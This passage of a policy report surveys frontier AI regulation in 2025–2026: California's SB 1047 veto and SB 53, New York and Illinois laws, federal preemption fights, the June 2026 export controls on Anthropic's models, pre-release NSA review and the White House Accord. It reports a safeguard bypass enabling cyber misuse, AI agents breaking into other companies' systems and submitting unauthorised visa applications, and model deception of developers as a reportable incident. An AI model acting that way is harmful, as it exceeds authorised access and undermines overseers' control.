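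Public objections had some effect even in 2023. The final Interim Measures exempted research and services not offered to the public. They also dropped a requirement to retrain a model within three months of discovering prohibited output, and replaced a duty to guarantee accurate training data with a duty to take effective steps to improve it. Still, the public had only a month to comment, and the CAC faced neither an elected opposition it had to win over nor a court likely to strike down its speech rules. Its notices list the services that complete filing but not those that fail or give up, so outsiders can't tell how often it blocks a launch or why.

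A democracy could adopt the filing procedure without the political test. It could require filing for models above a certain level of capability, publish the reasons for refusals and let companies appeal. But a legislature would first have to grant an agency the necessary powers, unless one already had them, and appeals would take time. The agency would also need a reliable way to test for dangerous capabilities, which the Chinese review lacks.

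## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since adopted laws modelled on it.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have given developers duties at every stage to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

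- Before training a model, they had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol.
- Before releasing it, or using it internally for anything beyond training and testing, they had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. If the risk was unreasonable, they could not go ahead.
- Afterwards, they had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

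Developers would have judged the risk themselves, so the bill did not amount to licensing, but the Attorney General could have sought an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30% for later violations. The bill would also have made cloud companies check customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. A new Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, would have approved updates to the definition of a covered model.

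Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size instead of by how people use them. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. It would also hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

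The objection about size can't fully explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047, because SB 53 has the same compute threshold and also leaves out small, specialised models. Newsom wanted adaptable rules, but SB 1047 was more adaptable than SB 53. A state agency would have updated SB 1047's compute threshold every year from 2027, whereas under SB 53 an agency can only recommend changes to the legislature. The bills differ most in the duties they impose on developers, so SB 1047's strict duties and the threat of lawsuits probably influenced the veto more than the threshold did.

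### What California passed instead

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise on rules for AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill, but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would publish more about their models, and whistleblowers, outside evaluators and incident reports would help others check what the companies published.

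Bommasani and colleagues also argued that governments shouldn't wait for observed harm, since simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies count as evidence too. Like Collingridge, they warned that early design choices are hard to reverse.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They have to:

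- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns

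The law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and retaliation against safety staff who report it.

SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement, its checks on cloud customers, the Board and the audits. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. According to a later California Legislature analysis, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors and made assessments of internal use confidential. Under SB 53, a company can release a model that its own published assessment shows to be dangerous, as long as its framework allows this.

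For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, $1 million is less than half an hour's sales. But the Attorney General doesn't have to prove harm, because failing to file a required report or breaking the company's own framework is enough. SB 53 therefore makes safety promises enforceable, which the White House commitments were not. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so SB 53 would permit a change like Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge in February 2026. Zhu's proposed list of changes would make such revisions easier to spot.

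Some developers fall outside California's SB 53 or its penalties. Bommasani and colleagues name DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model, but training its base model took about a thirtieth of the computation needed to meet the law's threshold. Smaller frontier developers have to publish a basic report on each model and disclose incidents, but only large ones can be fined. A start-up could raise billions of dollars and train a leading model without risking a fine, as long as its revenue stayed low.

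The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured. If a model breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone or causing enormous damage, its developer must report this only if the model also deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, and the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. SB 1047 would have covered more, including any unrequested behaviour by a model that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

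Much of what SB 53 requires developers to publish was already public. The legislature noted that the major developers were publishing frameworks voluntarily, and a company can include the required model report in the system card it already releases. The newer information is confidential because California's public-records law does not apply to incident reports, summaries of internal risks or whistleblowers' reports. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of the incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. SB 53 requires no public count of either before then, so it is hard for outsiders to judge what the law achieved in its first year.

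### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, after removing a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December but insisted on changes. She complained that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

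The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Much of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* matches SB 53 word for word, but parts of it are stricter. A framework must describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk, whereas California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. Large developers also need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists owners and contacts, so the requirement is more like registering a business than getting approval for a model. Developers' fees will pay for the office that enforces the act.

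Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies annual independent audits as the main difference from the other two laws. The penalties in the table come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, and the revenue test comes from the Daily Herald.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
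|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations in training | Models trained with very large amounts of computation |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Published framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
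| Deadline if there is imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
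| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except frameworks and audits |

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audits will check whether a developer complies with the law. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that follows a weak framework. The developer also hires the auditor, so the auditor may depend on the developer in the way that outside testers already complain about. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

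Audits under SB 1047 would have begun in January 2026, two years earlier than in Illinois. If time horizons double every four and a half months, they would double more than five times in those two years. At the same rate, they would grow about sixfold between one annual Illinois audit and the next, so an auditor may spend much of the year examining models that the developer has already replaced.

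### The fight over preemption

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption then turned to the White House. In December President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump argued that the United States needed a single national framework to keep pace with China. His adviser David Sacks said the administration would leave children's online safety laws alone.

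An executive order can't repeal a state law. To block SB 53, for example, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Threatening to withhold money may work faster. The order told the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, and told other agencies to consider withholding grants.

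Opposition to the order came from both parties. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said that "an executive order can't block states". Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that only Congress could preempt state laws, and that it had twice declined to do so. The order did not stop the states that were already writing frontier AI laws. Hochul signed RAISE the same month, and seven months later Illinois went further than either New York or California. The order may have discouraged other states from introducing bills, but that effect is hard to measure.

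Congress could preempt state laws, which the order cannot do. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would have preempted state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, renewable by Congress. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have displaced a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data.

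Three years is eight doublings at the rate since GPT-4. If federal duties replaced the state ones on the day preemption began, developers would face one set of rules and the public might lose little. But legislators usually give companies time to prepare, as the EU did. If Congress preempted the state laws at once and its own duties began a year later, developers would have no frontier safety duties under American law for that year, which is more than two doublings.

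SB 53 and RAISE offer a partial solution by letting the state accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. The state must withdraw its acceptance if that changes. Congress could likewise wait to preempt state laws until equivalent federal duties are in force. A newer version of the draft's safety bill would preempt only weaker state laws. California's legislators also see some value in preemption, since SB 53 displaces city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since January 2025.

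### States as regulators of frontier AI

Supporters of state regulation point out that the states acted while Congress did not. Hochul called New York's law part of a common benchmark among leading technology states "as the federal government lags behind", according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. But the states were early only by American standards. SB 53's duties began 37 months after ChatGPT's launch, five months after the EU's duties and more than two years after China's.

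A better argument for state regulation is location. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, which gives the state authority over the places where those companies build and test their models. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use of models, while lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model before it is on the market. A California law can also protect an employee in San Francisco who reports a danger, and such reports are often the quickest way for outsiders to learn of it.

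States can also revive ideas that others abandoned. California and New York had dropped audits before Illinois adopted them. If the Illinois audits prove useless, other states can avoid copying them, whereas a mistake in federal law would affect the whole country.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three state laws as "a de facto national compliance standard", which so far fits better than Levi and colleagues' phrase, an "emerging patchwork". A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three ordinary deadlines, so the different deadlines don't create the conflicting duties that critics usually warn about. The company will still have to send similar documents to several agencies, but that is a small burden for one with revenue above $500 million. Conflicts could appear later, since New York's new office can write its own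 rules and more states may pass laws.

Lack of expertise is a more serious problem. California and Illinois send incident reports to emergency-management agencies, while New York has put its new office inside its financial regulator. Reading companies' summaries may not take many specialists, but checking a claim that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon is much harder. Some of the relevant knowledge is classified, and state officials can see it only if a federal agency clears them. Newsom rejected the idea that California has no role in national-security risks, but he cited guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute as an example of the evidence the state should use. For now, state agencies are better placed to collect information than to test models. California and New York can both pass incident reports on to federal agencies that can do more with them.

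State laws also affect people who had no vote on them. Developers release the same models nationwide, so a California law can change a product in Texas. Transparency laws are mostly harmless in this respect, because anyone can read a published framework and Texans lose little when California requires one. It would matter much more if one state could delay a release for the whole country. Harm from AI also crosses state lines, and legislators in Ohio may have little influence over how a California developer tests its models.

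The text of SB 53 does not limit it to companies based in California, and RAISE covers any frontier model operating even partly in New York. This addresses the common worry that companies would move to another state, because to escape RAISE a developer would have to leave the New York market as well as move its offices. States would have more trouble collecting a fine from a foreign company with no American assets, so they have less influence over the Chinese developers that critics of regulation worry about most.

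### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats took six governorships from Republicans in November 2026 and now hold 30, their first majority since 2011 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They also won full control of six more state governments. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. Lau and colleagues expect that states may now move faster than Congress.

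However, many of the winning party's promises concerned data centres and digital surveillance, and a state can pass laws on both without regulating frontier models. One-party control doesn't guarantee strict rules either, since a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after a Democratic legislature passed it.

Democrats also won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. If any of these states copies the existing laws, its attorney general will probably be the only official who can sue developers for violations. Until then, the new attorneys general can use their states' consumer-protection laws, for example against a company that misleads customers about the safety of its models.

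## The White House's orders and agreements of 2026

President Trump set out to block state AI laws in December 2025, but he spent much of 2026 building federal checks on AI. On his first day in office, he had revoked a Biden-era requirement that developers share their safety tests with the government. Anthropic's Mythos models and an OpenAI cybersecurity model later alarmed officials in Washington, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

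### The order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models in late May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. It cancelled the event after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks campaigned overnight against the order, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", and Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China. He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

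The main change was to how long the government gets with a new model. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some people in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If time horizons double every four and a half months, they grow by about 58% in 90 days and 16% in 30. BGR also noted that the draft had agencies consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology directly, while the signed order goes through the Secretary of Commerce. The institute houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian testing body for frontier models.

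Under the order, which the government published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a review works like this:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
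2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure protect themselves.

The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners. The public may wait considerably longer, because the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves.

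The definition covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. Much of the rest of the order also concerns cyber defence, including a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Early access makes sense for cyber defence because a hospital or utility can use the model to find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

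Under the signed order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. The limit applies only to that section, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. A third clause denies anyone the right to enforce the order in court. A company therefore could not rely on the limit if officials used a different law.

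Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Lennett quotes two critics who disagree about how much the order does. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the idea that it was voluntary a "continuing fiction".

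### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days later the government used a different law.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a second new model, Mythos 5. Anthropic shuts both down for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected organisations |
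| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins to restore access |

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21pm in Washington, three days after the public launch (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). It covered foreigners living in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

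Officials worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Amazon researchers had found it. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the weakness could make a cyber weapon operable.

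Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, in which the letter contained no details of the concern and officials had presented only verbal evidence. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models. Before the launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked across a broad range of tasks. Anthropic admitted that no developer could make perfect safeguards, but argued that recalling models over narrow weaknesses would halt nearly all new releases.

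The two sides disagreed about how much dangerous work the method made possible, a technical question that a published test could have helped to settle. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to understate the problem. But if the company was right about other models, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have switched to one of them, and the directive would have added little safety.

Some observers suspected that the June directive reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive. Rozenshtein also mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion somewhat, but OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order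 after its own.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 26 June that talks with Anthropic had made "significant progress", according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. The website Noqta (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work on standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. If so, officials privately obtained promises that no published rule required. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

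### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. These letters take effect without public consultation, and the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

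American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights of a model would probably count. But a customer who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, without ever seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that this is a release:

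- The department explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not count.
- It has treated cloud computing, which also lets customers use software remotely, as a service outside these rules.
- Sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, with a foreigner in the United States does not count either, although an engineer can sometimes work out the original source code from it.

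The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The object-code rule weakens this reply, because someone could also reconstruct protected technology from object code with enough work. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

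The regulation the department cited also fits the directive poorly. It concerns military-intelligence users from specific countries, such as Russia and China, but the directive covered foreigners from every country, including American allies. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

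Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written with the text available, calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left a court with little to decide. Unless a court or Congress settles the legal question, officials can use the same power on another model.

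### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had meanwhile prepared GPT-5.6, whose most powerful version is called Sol. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy raised concerns about it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI launched the models for only about 20 government-approved organisations (the figure is from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback on them.

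OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* attributes the limited launch to a government request. OpenAI's own tests had placed Sol below the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI complied because it saw this as the quickest route to a wider release, which followed in July, but it opposed making such a process the "long-term default". The German broadcaster DW reports that the company objected because the process kept the best tools from people who could use them.

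OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But it had just watched a competitor lose two models after, by Sacks's account, refusing a request. Suppose that waiting costs a company W days of sales, and that refusal would lead to a shutdown of S days with probability p. Leaving other costs aside, it pays to wait when

p × S > W.

A company that expected a shutdown of 18 days would accept a two-week wait only if it put the probability of a shutdown if it refused above 78%. On 26 June, however, Fable 5 had already been unavailable for two weeks, and nobody outside the government knew when the controls would end. A company that feared a six-month shutdown would wait even if it put the probability at 8%. The lack of a time limit on the controls makes a request much harder to refuse, even if officials rarely punish anyone.

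### Pre-release review since August

The administration finished its review framework by the order's 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026).

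The order classifies the test for covered models, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret, since its questions could show foreign hackers what the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to do well on them. The same case does not apply to the procedure, because publishing who decides, how long they have and what a company can do if it disagrees would not help an attacker.

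Secrecy is hardest on companies that were not at the meeting. Nolan reports that smaller developers are unhappy with it, and Semafor points out that they may have to decide whether to join a scheme without ever seeing its details. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. For companies outside the United States, their own governments may also object if they hand an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

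The framework followed agreements that CAISI announced in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Semafor expected the new reviews to resemble evaluations already under way. Since August, developers have had a new way to get a classified ruling on a model and a standard procedure to follow, at least if the government has briefed them. Outsiders can't check how often reviews take the full 30 days or whether officials ask for changes.

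Critics argue that the government was already licensing models before the framework existed. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called its use of older powers "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described the system since Mythos as "informal" licensing without consistent rules. Their description fits June 2026 well, when one company waited for the government to clear its customers and another had to negotiate with officials to get its models back. Whether it still fits is less clear, and depends on what happens when a company refuses a review or releases a model that worries the NSA.

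The American system is less open than the Chinese one in one respect. China's standards committee published the 31 risks its review covers and the pass marks for its tests, so a company can at least prepare. The NSA's threshold is secret, and the order does not require the government to explain its decisions publicly.

### The White House Accord

By September the administration was under pressure to do more, because agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. Trump chose another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. When six companies signed it on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In an order he signed the same day, Trump told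 federal officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The Accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and that stop models from hacking or reaching systems they should not
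- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes them
- an independent outside auditor that also assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign. The Accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law.

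California could still enforce some of the promises, but only if a company chose to copy the Accord's controls into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and some plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. If a law required everyone to take the same precautions, the companies would not need to agree on them privately.

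CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the six companies finally set some dates.

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

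These dates come before Illinois's mandatory audits, which begin in January 2028. But a company can hire an auditor by December 31 and not let the auditor examine anything until much later. The three months between the signing and the first deadline allow for about two-thirds of a doubling, but by Liu's test the Accord doesn't end the governance lag.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

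The Force has 120 days to report. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from the adoption of its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which makes the report due on 12 February 2027. At that meeting, members agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability". These subjects are broader than the June order's. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

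They did warn companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Clayton was referring to a recent case involving Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk (2026). Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report the incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

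Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the task force, is to build a system for developers to report break-ins, bypassed safeguards and other problems. Clayton told an interviewer that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the task force was considering making reports mandatory. The task force can't fine a developer for reporting an incident late. For now it relies mostly on pressure and on the powers its members have through their other jobs, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power to sue companies that deceive consumers.

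### The executive as a regulator

The Commerce Department took three days to act in June, about 2% of a doubling time and faster than any other government body in these cases. The European Commission took six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in to send its first formal questions. A power that works within hours would be valuable for a model that could help attackers disable hospitals, and only an executive agency is likely to have such a power.

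Acting quickly also makes mistakes more likely, and the June directive included few ways to catch them. The government reversed it after 18 days, so in one sense it met Collingridge's test of corrigibility. But Anthropic had no published criteria to argue from and no set route of appeal, so it had to negotiate with the officials who had issued the order. The Transformer commentary *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. The shutdown also took the models away from people who were using them to find and fix flaws.

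The directive was also too narrow. It applied only to Anthropic, and in the race model, restricting one leading company can help a less careful rival overtake it. Export controls also can't restrict Americans' use of a model. The June controls affected users everywhere only because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality. A company that could do so could have kept serving its American customers, including any criminals among them.

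Presidents can also change policy suddenly, as Trump did with the May draft. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues for legislation because a law would bind the next administration as well as this one.

The administration has also spread the work among bodies with very different strengths.

| Body | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Classified knowledge of cyberattacks and foreign hackers | Works in secret, and foreign developers may not trust it |
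| Commerce Department's export-control office | Can impose a binding restriction at once | Can restrict only exports, and may lack authority over remote use |
| CAISI | Civilian testers with agreements to examine models before release | Cannot order a company to hold a model back |
| Super Intelligence Force | Brings intelligence, defence and consumer-protection officials together | Has no power of its own to penalise a company |

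The NSA is the natural choice to test models' hacking ability, because many of the best comparisons are classified. But it is a poor choice to run the whole system, because its expertise covers only some of the risks from frontier AI and it has a conflict of interest. The agency breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so it might want to exploit the flaws a new model finds before anyone repairs them. Putting the director of national intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force does little to ease that concern.

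A civilian body would be better placed to lead. It could publish its procedures, cover biological risks and loss of control, and ask the NSA for classified cyber tests. Foreign developers would also have less reason to refuse testing. The main disadvantage is that CAISI, the obvious candidate, has no authority over a company that ignores its findings. The export-control office has authority, but in June it relied on someone else's findings.

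The defence website War on the Rocks makes a similar distinction between creating an evaluator and giving someone the power to act on its results. It calls on Congress to do both, and to require written findings, strict time limits, proportionate measures and court review. Under such a law the government could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to give Anthropic its reasons and say when the restriction would expire.

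## Testing by a government institute and by private auditors

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models but has no power to act on what it finds. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in early 2025. Developers choose whether to let it test their models, and it can't block a release.

CAISI has the same legal weakness and started with much less money. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became UK AISI, while Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor. A British law could give UK AISI firmer authority. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill by September 2026.

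### What a test before release can show

Most outside testers work remotely. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, developers usually let them query a version of the model through an API, and sometimes provide a version without safeguards. Removing the safeguards is valuable because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The testers give the model tasks and any tools it needs, run each task several times and count the successes.

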